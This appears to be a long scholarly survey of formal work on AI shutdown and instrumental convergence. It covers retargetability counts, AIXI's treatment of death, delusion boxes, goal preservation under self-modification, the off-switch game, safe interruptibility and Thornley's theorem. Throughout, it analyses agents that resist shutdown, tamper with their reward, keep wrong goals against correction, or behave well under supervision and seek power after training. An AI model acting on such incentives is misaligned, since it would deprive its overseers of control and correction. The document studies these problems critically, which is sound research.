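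Suppose developers train a robot in one building and move it to another, where it can press a switch to turn itself off or walk through a corridor to a workshop or a library. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going to either room and staying there earns 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 times that room's reward, while switching off earns the reward for Off once. If the reward is 1 for Off, 0.1 for the workshop, and 0 for the corridor and library, switching off earns 1 and going to the workshop earns 0.9, so the robot switches off. If we swap the rewards for Off and the workshop, switching off earns only 0.1 and going to the workshop earns 9.

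The exchange works for any goal that favours shutdown. Such a goal must give Off a higher reward than either room, since a room's reward would count nine times. After the exchange, the room has the higher reward and still gets more visits. The exchange affects only states that the robot never saw in training, so the new goal is also training-compatible. With *n* suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has *n* partners that don't, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals favour staying on. That is two-thirds for two rooms and 90% for nine.

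These fractions can greatly understate the effect. If the rewards in the new building are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, our robot switches itself off about one time in a thousand. The patient robot in the earlier building did so one time in three, because it could keep collecting reward in Off.

If rewards can be negative, the theorem fails. Suppose Off gives the robot a reward of −1 once, while each room gives it −0.5 at every step. The robot switches off because staying on would give it about −4.5 in total, and it still switches off if Off swaps rewards with either room. Training in the first building may not have settled whether a trained system's goal assigns any reward to shutting down, or whether continuing to exist can have negative value for it.

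The argument also seems to require that the new building be out of reach during training, a condition Krakovna and Kramar don't list. Suppose a door led from the training building to the new one, and the robot never went through it during training. A goal that makes the new workshop extremely attractive would conflict with that behaviour, so some exchanges would produce goals that are not training-compatible.

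Because the two buildings are cut off from each other, however, training does not affect the robot's choice. Training fixes the rewards in the old building, but the choice depends only on rewards in the new one. The theorem about trained agents therefore becomes another theorem about agents with random goals.

### Are the compatible goals equally likely?

Krakovna and Kramar turn their count into a prediction by assuming that training is equally likely to pick any of the compatible goals. They list this among several simplifying assumptions they would like later work to relax. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the assumption is implausible and that the result depends on it.

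He imagines that you come across somebody's unattended pet albino snake, a situation you have never been in before. You could walk away, but you could also steal the snake, kill it or use it to frighten children. Adding more options like these would hardly change the chance that you walk away, because you have learned about theft and cruelty from other cases. Similarly, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. Under the equal-likelihood assumption, however, each goal that favours walking away is no more likely than a version of it that favours theft, whatever the agent has learned about other snakes.

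Thorstad's objection can be stated in terms of the retargetability theorem, which requires every rearranged target to stay within the set of targets under consideration. Suppose a robot's reward depends on whether it has obeyed a request and how much work it has done, and training fixed the weight of each. Those weights still apply in the new building. Giving Off the workshop's reward would mean rewarding obedience as if it were work, and no goal with those weights does that. So even if the new building is entirely unfamiliar, only one goal may be compatible with the robot's training.

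Thorstad also raises a more general objection, which he calls motivational inertness, to results of this kind, including those of Turner and colleagues. An agent acts on the values it has, not on those it would have after a rearrangement. The number of rearrangements that favour a behaviour matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values. In Thorstad's example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would describe a possible person, but not one he could easily have become. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, without making him more dangerous.

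This objection has force because developers know a good deal about the agent's training, even if they can't tell what goal it produced. If observers knew nothing about how the agent got its goal, the objection would be weak, because they would have no better guide than treating possible goals symmetrically.

A defender of the theorem can allow some goals to be more likely than others. Suppose each goal that favours shutdown is matched with nine that favour staying on. If training makes the shutdown goal ten times as likely as each of the nine, the agent still has a 47% chance of staying on. The shutdown goal has to be a hundred times as likely to reduce that chance to 8%. A moderately effective training process could therefore leave a serious problem when many more goals favour staying on than shutdown.

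The calculation assumes that the ratio stays the same as the number of partners grows. Thorstad's example of the old lady suggests that it often doesn't. Someone with a 1% chance of committing a crime against her doesn't become more likely to commit one when we draw finer distinctions among the crimes. The same small probability is spread over more options. So we can infer little from the number of partners until we know how the training process distributes probability among them.

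### What goal misgeneralization shows

The best evidence on that question comes from cases where training produced the wrong goal. Besides the CoinRun agent, Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When it was put in a place with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to chop down trees as fast as it could where trees were abundant, then caused deforestation elsewhere. These cases confirm one part of Krakovna and Kramar's argument, that good performance in training can leave the goal undetermined.

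However, these two examples count against the assumption that all compatible goals are equally likely. With the coin in a new place, the CoinRun agent was in states it had never visited, so almost any spot in the level could have had the highest reward under some compatible goal. The agent went to the end, as it always had. The agent with the keys also pursued something that had been useful throughout training. In both cases the wrong goal was a simple extension of the old behaviour, which is how Thorstad expects trained systems to generalize, but the result was not what the developers wanted.

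A better way to defend the worry is therefore to look for wrong goals that training would favour, instead of relying on the counting. Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes a scenario in which agents come to value staying alive and gaining resources for their own sake, because both improved their performance on a wide range of training tasks. This would be a large-scale version of the agent with the keys. A developer could look for it by checking whether survival and resources correlated with reward in nearly every task.

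*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) proposes another mechanism. Suppose a capable system has a far-reaching goal that its developers wouldn't approve of. As long as it expects supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, it will behave well and earn high reward, which reinforces the goal that motivated the good behaviour. Once it notices that training is over, it can seek power more directly. If that is right, more training examples won't necessarily help, because the system will behave well in those too. But the argument assumes the system already has a misaligned goal and understands its own situation, so it better explains how such a goal could survive training than how it would arise.

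Thorstad doubts that misgeneralization will lead to anything close to catastrophe. He points out that the standard examples involve very simple systems and that broader training leaves less room for such mistakes. He told the language model GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. Its answer was no, with sensible moral reasons.

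That answer is evidence that the model understands what people would want. Turner's dissertation had already made the counterargument that an AI may know what its designers wanted without acting on it. The broad training that Thorstad relies on does make a system less likely to misunderstand a request to shut down. But finding out whether the system will comply requires testing what it does when compliance conflicts with its task, and experimenters have begun to run such tests on language models.

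Thorstad still finds something useful in the theorem. Current training may include few shutdown requests and little experience of catastrophic risk, and adding more of both could make systems safer. This is a more useful version of Krakovna and Kramar's concern because it depends on how much new situations resemble those in training, which developers can influence.

### Convergence over goals and convergence over plans

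In his dissertation, Turner predicted from his theorems that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and he put the chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70%. In January 2026, in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, he argued against a way of using such results that he had come to consider mistaken. He was responding to Zack Davis's remark that instrumental convergence is a fact about reality, or the space of possible plans, and has nothing to do with AI psychology.

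Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals, habits and method of searching for plans. He thinks Davis's remark confuses instrumental convergence, which is a claim about goals, with a claim about plans that he calls success-conditioned convergence. This second claim is that most plans that would achieve some very hard goal involve dangerous behaviour.

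In 2023, Rob Bensinger imagined drawing a plan at random from all those that would achieve something like running a human mind on a computer, with probabilities that depend on each plan's length. He argued that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone, whether or not the AI that found it was hostile, because the danger would be in the task.

Turner replies that an AI doesn't draw plans at random. Something in the AI selects one, and different methods of selection give different results. One possible method considers only success:

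f(Plans) = the plan *p* with the highest SuccessProbability(*p*)

One method selects the plan most likely to succeed. Another considers only safe plans and selects the one most likely to succeed. Suppose the best plan for some project succeeds 95% of the time but harms bystanders, and the best harmless plan succeeds 80% of the time. The first method selects the harmful plan and the second selects the harmless one. Turner calls the difference of 15 percentage points the alignment tax. Its size depends on the world, but whether the AI accepts the lower chance of success depends on the AI's psychology. If no safe plan can succeed, the task itself is dangerous, whatever the AI is like.

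He applies the same point to the claim about goals. His theorem with Tadepalli depends on assumptions about how a goal leads to a choice, and some decision rules don't meet them. The rules in the table above all respond symmetrically to utilities, unlike the obedient quantilizer, which switched itself off under every goal.

Turner doesn't claim that advanced AI will be safe. He allows that a weaker claim might hold, namely that optimizing hard for success will by default produce systems that select dangerous plans, partly because such plans are so common.

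One commenter objected that what Turner calls psychology is just a probability distribution over policies, which need not describe how the system thinks. This seems correct, but Turner's argument survives it, since any such distribution still has to come from somewhere. Another commenter defended counting by comparing it to two connected containers of gas with a sliding door between them. Almost none of the possible arrangements put many more particles on one side than the other, which is a good explanation of why a person closing the door will fail to trap most of them on one side. In principle, a device could track every particle and open the door only for those going the right way, but we can predict that a person won't manage this without discussing their psychology. The commenter didn't insist that AI is like this, only that Turner hadn't shown that it isn't. Turner disagreed in part,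 maintaining that one can't attribute the outcome to the space of programs as opposed to the way we pick programs from it.

Counting works for the gas because collisions keep scattering the particles over all the possible arrangements, whatever the person at the door wants. Training has no comparable scattering process, and the CoinRun agent shows that its results can be far from random. But training can still favour dangerous plans. In the example above, if developers reward only success, a system that harms bystanders earns its reward 95% of the time, compared with 80% for a system that spares them. The alignment tax then affects which psychology the training produces, unless the developers can detect and penalize the harm.

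## Universal learning agents, and whether they protect themselves and their goals

Most of the agents discussed so far already knew how their world worked. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has to learn this. At each step it takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate, and gives each a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI then shifts weight toward the environments that fit the evidence it receives, and always picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

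No computer could run AIXI, but it is a useful test case because it drops the assumptions that the agent knows its environment and that only the current state affects what happens next. It still maximizes perfectly, so imperfect maximization cannot explain any change in its drives.

AIXI stands outside its environment, so nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him. We therefore need to define what death would mean for AIXI before we can ask whether it would protect itself.

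### Death as the end of reward

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines death as receiving no more observations or rewards. AIXI's hypotheses already allow for this because they are programs. Some programs stop producing output, and no general method can exclude them all in advance. The probabilities AIXI assigns to what it might see next can therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.7 and the only other a probability of 0.2, the missing 0.1 is its estimate of the chance that it is about to die.

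AIXI calculates an action's value by multiplying each reward by its probability and adding the results, so the missing probability adds nothing. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death led to a state where the reward is 0 forever.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.4 at every step while it is running, and can press a switch that shuts it down permanently. With a discount rate of 0.9, the weights on all the steps add up to 10, so staying on is worth 4. Pressing the switch is worth 0, so the robot stays on. If its designers subtract 1 from every reward, staying on is worth 10 × −0.6 = −6, while pressing the switch is still worth 0, so the robot presses it.

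In an ordinary Markov decision process, this change would not affect the robot's choice. Off would be a state like any other, so its reward would also fall by 1, and the robot would compare −6 with −10. The choice reverses here because death has no reward to subtract from. Two theorems generalize this result to any agent that knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that means certain, immediate death, as long as it has a better option. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can.

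Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use this as a tripwire by building a system that will destroy itself once it is capable enough to do so. They admit that a suicidal machine would also be dangerous, partly because its owners would probably want to switch it back on. A robot that expects a reward of −0.6 at every step after a restart has a motive to make restarting impossible.

Even when all rewards are positive, a large enough reward can lead an agent to risk its survival. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an environment with two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 1, and the risky action gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of killing the agent first. If rewards at successive steps are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so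 the agent plays safe. If the risky action gave a reward of 4, always taking it would be worth 4/3, and the agent would accept an even chance of death at every step.

### What a survivor learns about danger

An agent that learns from experience can underestimate danger because it can't observe its own death. Suppose a robot starts out thinking that the floor is equally likely to be safe or to have a 10% chance of destroying it at each step. After surviving 50 steps, it puts the probability that the floor is dangerous at about 0.5%, and its estimate of the risk of the next step has fallen from 5% to 0.05%. This reasoning is sound, since most robots that survive 50 steps are on safe floors. But a robot that has been lucky on a dangerous floor can't correct its estimate, because the only evidence of the danger would be its own destruction.

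Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death, given the actions it actually takes, shrinks toward zero even if the true risk doesn't. It can still believe that other actions, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it, because it learns nothing about actions it never tries. It becomes sure that "it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". As a result, AIXI with positive rewards takes fewer and fewer precautions against the risks it has survived, though it values survival as much as ever.

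### Is the missing probability really death?

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of dying. A program that stops making predictions may just be a poor model of the world. They propose treating the missing probability as complete ignorance about what comes next, and study an agent that responds by assuming the worst.

If the lowest possible reward is 0, this agent values everything as before, because the worst that can follow is a reward of 0 forever. But subtracting a constant from every reward no longer reverses its choice. Suppose the first robot's rewards range from 0 to 1, and its designers again subtract 1. The worst that can follow the switch is now −1 at every step, or −10 in total. Staying on is worth −6, so the robot stays on.

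Strangely, the new rule makes the agent take the risky action in the same two-action environment where it previously chose the safe one. The lowest reward there is 1, so the agent assumes that it will get at least 1 per step whatever happens, which makes the risky action worth 4/3. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance doesn't in itself justify pessimism.

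They also extend AIXI from rewards to a much wider class of utility functions, which assign a value to the agent's whole history. If the missing probability does mean death, designers have to specify how good each possible life is if it ends early. The agent's attitude to survival then depends partly on the values they chose, and less on how useful survival is for some other goal.

### Agents that can fake their own inputs

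*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) compares four variants of AIXI with different goals. The first seeks reward, the second tries to reach a particular goal that it recognizes from its observations, the third tries to predict its observations correctly, and the fourth tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. Each can use a "delusion box" to replace its observations with anything it chooses.

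The reward-seeker programs the box to show it the maximum reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't have to be sure that the box exists. For example, if it expects an average reward of 0.4 without the box, it will use the box once it is more than 62.5% confident that there is one. The goal-seeker shows itself the observations that count as success, and the prediction-seeker shows itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeker has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn anything about the world from observations it has programmed itself.

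Ring and Orseau then make the agents mortal by placing their code in the environment, where something could change it.

| Agent | Relies on the delusion box? | Behaviour when its code can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Yes | Acts just like an agent that values only survival |
| Goal-seeking | Usually | Finds safety and then deludes itself, or pursues the goal in the real world, depending on the goal |
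| Prediction-seeking | Yes | Protects its code, but the box blinds it to threats |
| Knowledge-seeking | No | Protects its code in order to keep learning |

The result for the reward-seeker covers a simplified case in which any change to its code produces an unintelligent program that sets the box to show a reward of 0. The agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly when its code is intact, so it is scored in the same way as an agent whose only goal is survival. The reward-seeker also still observes the world accurately, because it needs to fake only the reward. Ring and Orseau argue for most of their conclusions informally rather than proving them.

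Survival plays a larger part for the deluded reward-seeker than for Omohundro's chess robot, which also has to play chess. The reward-seeker already has all the reward it can get, so its only remaining task is to keep getting it. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, negotiating and eliminating threats as ways for the goal-seeker to reach safety, and these would also work for a reward-seeker.

This too depends on where zero lies in the reward range. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the agent could get at most 0 from the box at every step. Death has the same value under Martin and colleagues' definition, so the agent would have no reason to guard the box.

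Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best design for a generally intelligent machine, in the sense that it would behave as its designers intended. It could still be harmful, because an agent that wants to find out everything about its surroundings may have good reason to take them apart.

### Three ways to judge a changed self

An agent that can rewrite its own code could also change its goal. Gallow found only a bias toward keeping one's desires, partly because his agent might care about the change itself. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) assumes that the agent doesn't care about the change itself, and gets a more definite answer that depends on how the agent evaluates the future.

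Their example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface. By typing a command instead of a move, it can replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. They consider three kinds of agent:

- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment.
- An **ignorant** agent judges the future by its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to its code.
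- A **realistic** agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how the change would affect its behaviour.

Suppose the program plays one game per step and its utility is 1 for each win. It wins 60% of its games while it cares about chess, but would play carelessly and win only 10% after the change. With a discount rate of 0.9, the two options have these values:

| Agent | Keep the chess goal | Switch to "always 1" |
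|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 |

The hedonistic agent makes the change. Its later behavior depends on details that Everitt and colleagues leave open. If being switched off stops it from collecting its 1 per step, it becomes a survival agent much like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker. If its new utility function also gives the maximum value to being off, it will be indifferent to being switched off. The ignorant agent is indifferent to the change, so it might ruin itself by accident. An agent like AIXI, which assumes that its actions can't affect its own workings, is typically ignorant in this sense.

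Only the realistic agent has Omohundro's drive to preserve its goal. Everitt and colleagues prove that if it starts with an optimal policy, any new policy it adopts will also choose the best actions according to its original utility function. It can still rewrite itself to run faster. An earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) assumed that an agent changes itself only if it strictly gains, but the newer theorem holds even if the agent breaks ties at random.

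The theorem also assumes that the environment doesn't react to the change. This excludes Omohundro's example of an agent that acquires a taste for retribution and shows it to its rivals, because the change helps the agent only if the rivals respond to it. Agents that can inspect each other's code may therefore have reasons to change their goals that this theorem doesn't cover.

Goal preservation also does not stop an agent from deluding itself. If the chess program's goal is to receive reward, a realistic version will keep that goal but may still tamper with the chessboard software to make it report a win every time. If the designers gave the program the wrong goal, it will resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

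### The timing problem

Everitt and colleagues show what a realistic agent will do, but they don't show that a rational agent has to be realistic. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that instrumental rationality requires agents to take the means to the goals they have, but doesn't require them to keep those goals. Someone who abandons a goal no longer has it, so she isn't failing to take the means to any goal she has.

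For example, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever somebody offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to drop this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and she no longer had the goal on Tuesday, so she didn't act against her goal on either day. Southan accepts that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. He claims only that dropping it isn't irrational, and he doesn't predict what AI systems will do.

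The obvious reply is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday. In the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a critic argues this with a simplified version of one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. When she decides not to press it, she still wants the wall to be blue and knows that it won't be. The paper's answer is that she can't fail to achieve the goal while she still has it, because the failure comes later. The critic responds that an agent is irrational about means when it doesn't take a necessary means to its goal, whether or not the failure has happened yet.

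The critic is right about anyone who wants the wall to be blue, because that person compares a future with a blue wall to one without and presses the button. The paper's argument works better for goals that resemble a club's rules, which require members to pay dues but let them resign.

Whether Ronya has a reason to keep her goal depends on how we score her options. If we count the times she refuses cake while she has the goal, she scores 0 whether she keeps it or drops it, so she has no reason to prefer either. If we count the times she eats cake while she has the goal, she scores 1 for keeping it and 0 for dropping it. She is indifferent only if having a goal means avoiding violations of it. One commenter objected that most people wouldn't call something a goal if the agent doesn't care about achieving it.

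Another commenter pointed out the similarity to Everitt and colleagues' hedonistic agents. Southan replied that the argument isn't about such agents, since it includes no claim that an agent gains anything by changing its goal. He found it plausible that people will build AI systems that judge the future by their present values, and that such systems would protect those values. But then the prediction depends on how people build the systems, and it applies to fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind. Everitt and colleagues' theorem supports this last point, because only one of their three agents reliably keeps its goal.

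### Agents inside the world

*Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game from outside, as AIXI does, while Emmy is part of the world she is trying to understand. Real machines are like Emmy because their memory and processors are physical objects that they or other things can damage.

An agent like Emmy can also face threats to her goal from inside herself. To solve a hard problem, she may create smaller problem-solvers within her own mind, and these could end up with goals of their own. She then has to keep them weak, contained or aligned with her goal. Preserving her goal would therefore include controlling parts of her own mind, which AIXI never has to do.

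AIXI can't simply add itself to its model of the world, because its hypotheses cover only environments that a program could generate, and no program can compute what AIXI does. Wyeth and Hutter studied the most direct fix, joint AIXI, which tries to predict its own actions along with everything else. They tested it on a trivial environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next observation will match the action it just took.

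This is a worst case, and joint AIXI may never choose such a sequence itself. The failure also disappears in every deterministic environment if the agent rescales its predictions to add up to 1. But rescaling removes the missing probability that Martin and colleagues interpreted as death, so an agent that does this would need another way to represent its own death.

Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of an older approach, reflective AIXI. It gives the agent and its environments the same idealized source of answers, a reflective oracle, so that the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself. But reflective AIXI still has unlimited computing power, and Wyeth and Hutter say it isn't clear how it would treat improvements to itself. An agent that can already compute without limit has no use for a faster processor, so we can't use any of these models to test the parts of Bostrom's list of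 drives that concern cognitive enhancement and computing hardware.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on reflective oracles to describe agents that form beliefs about a universe that includes themselves. Such an agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so it can treat its choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Its starting weights also favour universes that contain similar agents, because one description can cover several of them. Two copies of such an agent can both cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other.

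This could weaken the drive to take resources from others. Suppose two copies of the paperclip-making robot are neighbours with 10 units of charge each, and a raid again uses up 2 units and captures 6. If only one raids, it ends up with 14 units and the other with 4. If both raid, each ends up with 8. An agent that takes its neighbour's choice as given gains 4 units by raiding, whatever the neighbour does. But an agent that is sure its copy will make the same choice expects to have 8 units if it raids and 10 if it doesn't, so it stays at home.

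With these numbers, the robot stays at home only if it thinks its neighbour is more than 83% likely to make the same choice. This reasoning would give a human farmer next door little protection, because the robot has much less reason to think that she decides the way it does. The two robots could even use the same reasoning to coordinate a raid on her farm.

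## Agents designed to accept shutdown

Researchers have proposed several designs for agents that would do useful work and still let people switch them off. Each design changes an assumption behind Omohundro's chess robot. If a robot no longer resists shutdown after that change, the assumption was part of the reason it resisted.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to maximize a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

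Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because the human lets the robot act only if the action is worth +10. The robot therefore does not disable its off switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad for the human. The reasoning is the same as in the standard theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that can use it.

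The robot defers to the human because it can learn something about its own goal from her decision. Uncertainty alone wouldn't make it defer. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would be worth only 1, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

### When the human makes mistakes

If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, good actions contribute 6(1 − *e*) to the value of waiting, and the bad ones she lets through contribute −4*e*. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, so acting at once, which is worth 2, is better if *e* is above 0.4. This threshold is also the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the robot defers only if the human is less likely to be wrong than it is. Once it is 95% confident that the action is good, it defers only if her error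 rate is below 5%.

Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also analysed a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. That robot waits if and only if

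σ² · E[π′(*U*)] > |μ| · Pr(*C*)

where π(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how steeply that probability rises with *U*, and *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The right-hand side is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The left-hand side grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests.

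*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the human is only boundedly rational, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain. But a robot made as uncertain as possible would no longer know which action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot is most valuable when it is exactly as uncertain as its evidence warrants, and that excess uncertainty reduces its value more when it has more actions to choose from.

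Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) that the incentive to defer can disappear if programmers make a mistake in the robot's model of what people value. In our example, if a mistake leads the robot to give the bad outcome a probability of 2% instead of 40%, it will bypass any human who it thinks errs more than 2% of the time. The switch then fails when people need it, because the same error makes the robot both dangerous and confident.

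Sven Neth, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), gives two further reasons why a robot might not defer. It might not value learning, since the theorem about free information doesn't hold for every way of making decisions. Even a robot that values learning might not be certain that it will learn what people prefer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another gap in their model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time, so that waiting for her decision has an expected value of 5. If the robot could instead disable the switch and run its own test, which errs only 5% of the time, the expected value would be 5.5. The robot would then disable the switch because it would believe that doing so benefits her.

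The off-switch game shows that an expected utility maximizer can have a reason to accept shutdown. But that reason holds only if the robot's goal is the human's welfare and it trusts her judgement more than its own. A robot whose only goal is to get more paperclips has no such reason, because the human's dislike of its plan gives it no information about how to get them.

### Learning rules that ignore interruptions

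A robot could also learn to avoid shutdown through trial and error, without reasoning about switches. Suppose it can work at an indoor bench, which earns a reward of 6, or walk to the yard gate. From the gate it can go out, which earns 10, or turn back, which earns nothing. Half the time, the operator makes it turn back.

The learning rule SARSA estimates the gate's value from what the robot goes on to do there, including the times it had to turn back. This estimate settles at about 5, so the robot stays at the bench, away from the interruptions. Another rule, Q-learning, estimates the gate's value from the best action available there, whatever the robot did on its last visit. This estimate stays at 10, so the robot keeps walking to the gate.

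Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved a general result of this kind in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarize it, off-policy methods such as Q-learning learn the same optimal policy with or without interruptions, given some limits on how often the interruptions occur. Off-policy methods can learn about one policy while following another. The limits are needed because an agent that is always interrupted before it reaches a state can't learn that state's value. SARSA needs a modification to have the same property.

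The result also depends on how the robot records an interruption. In the example, the operator replaces the robot's action, so Q-learning counts the visit as a case of turning back. If the operator cuts power to the wheels instead, the robot may record that it tried to go out and earned nothing. Q-learning will then lower its estimate of the value of going out, and the robot will avoid the gate.

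Safe interruptibility removes one way training could teach a system to avoid interruptions. It helps less with permanent shutdown, since a system that never runs again can't learn from being shut down. It also doesn't remove a system's motive to avoid shutdown if the system already understands what the switch does and has a goal that shutdown would frustrate.

### Thornley's theorem

Other designs change what the agent prefers. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues examined the idea of compensating the agent for shutdown. If a robot expects 10 from staying on and 0 from shutting down, its designers add 10 to its utility whenever a human presses the switch. The robot then gains nothing by resisting, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch, because it expects 10 either way.

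*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists assumptions under which this method makes an agent follow shutdown instructions. For example, the agent's behaviour must leave the human vigilant, and being cautious must not leave the agent worse off. Even then, the method guarantees only a weak version of the property Carey and Everitt want.

In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about why such designs are difficult, which Thorstad restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or make it more likely. The theorem assumes that the agent meets six conditions:

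- It ranks two options the same way whatever other options it has.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.
- It doesn't care about moving probability between prospects to which it is indifferent.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, only about what happens as a result.

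If such an agent prefers the outcome it expects if the button is not pressed to the one it expects if it is, it will reliably try to prevent the pressing. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to get the button pressed. Suppose the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4, and there is a 50% chance that someone presses the button if the agent leaves it alone. Leaving the button alone then has an expected value of 7. Reducing the chance to 10% gives an expected value of 9.4, and raising it to 90% gives 4.6, so the agent will try to reduce the chance. It would do the same if it valued shutting down at 9.9, as long as interfering had no downside for it.

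Unlike the theorems that count reward functions, this theorem makes no assumption about where the agent's goal came from. But its result is conditional, so to predict whether a particular agent will resist, we still have to know which of the two prospects it prefers.

### What a request tells the agent

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out the moment when somebody asks the agent to shut down. For example, when his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops it when told to because hearing the command changes its preference. Thorstad argues that a request could change an artificial agent's choice in two ways.

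A shutdown request could change the agent's beliefs, as in the off-switch game. Suppose that before the request, the agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 4. If the request leads it to believe that staying on carries a 10% chance of a disaster worth −100, staying on is now worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, and the agent prefers to shut down even though all six conditions still hold.

A shutdown request could also change how the agent values its own actions. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would violate the sixth condition if it didn't mind blocking a shutdown button that nobody had mentioned, but objected to blocking one after its operator had asked it to shut down.

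According to Thorstad, Thornley argued in 2024 that developers would find it hard to make agents that always do what people want, or to train a dependable aversion to manipulating the shutdown button. Thorstad replies that an agent can fall well short of perfect obedience without ignoring an urgent warning of catastrophe. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) agrees that developers should try to train the aversion and thinks even "a weak and patchy aversion" would help, but he worries that it might not be strong or general enough to cover every situation.

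Thorstad's objection applies to agents that care at least a little about people. An agent that wants only paperclips has no reason to respect a request, and a warning that many people will die doesn't by itself change how many paperclips it expects there to be. So for Thorstad and Thornley, much depends on how badly training could go wrong, which can't be determined from the theorem.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

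Thornley's own proposal is meant to work even if an agent has the wrong goal. The agent should have preferences between many possible courses of events up to shutdown when the shutdown time is the same, but no preference between any two with different shutdown times. For example, a paperclip-maker of this kind prefers making five paperclips to making four if it shuts down tonight in both cases. But it has no preference between shutting down tonight with five and shutting down tomorrow with fifty.

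Thornley's agent has incomplete preferences, like the traveller who couldn't choose between the sea and the mountains, so making the longer history better doesn't make the agent prefer it. This differs from the indifference that Soares and colleagues examined, because an indifferent agent starts to prefer an option as soon as that option is slightly improved.

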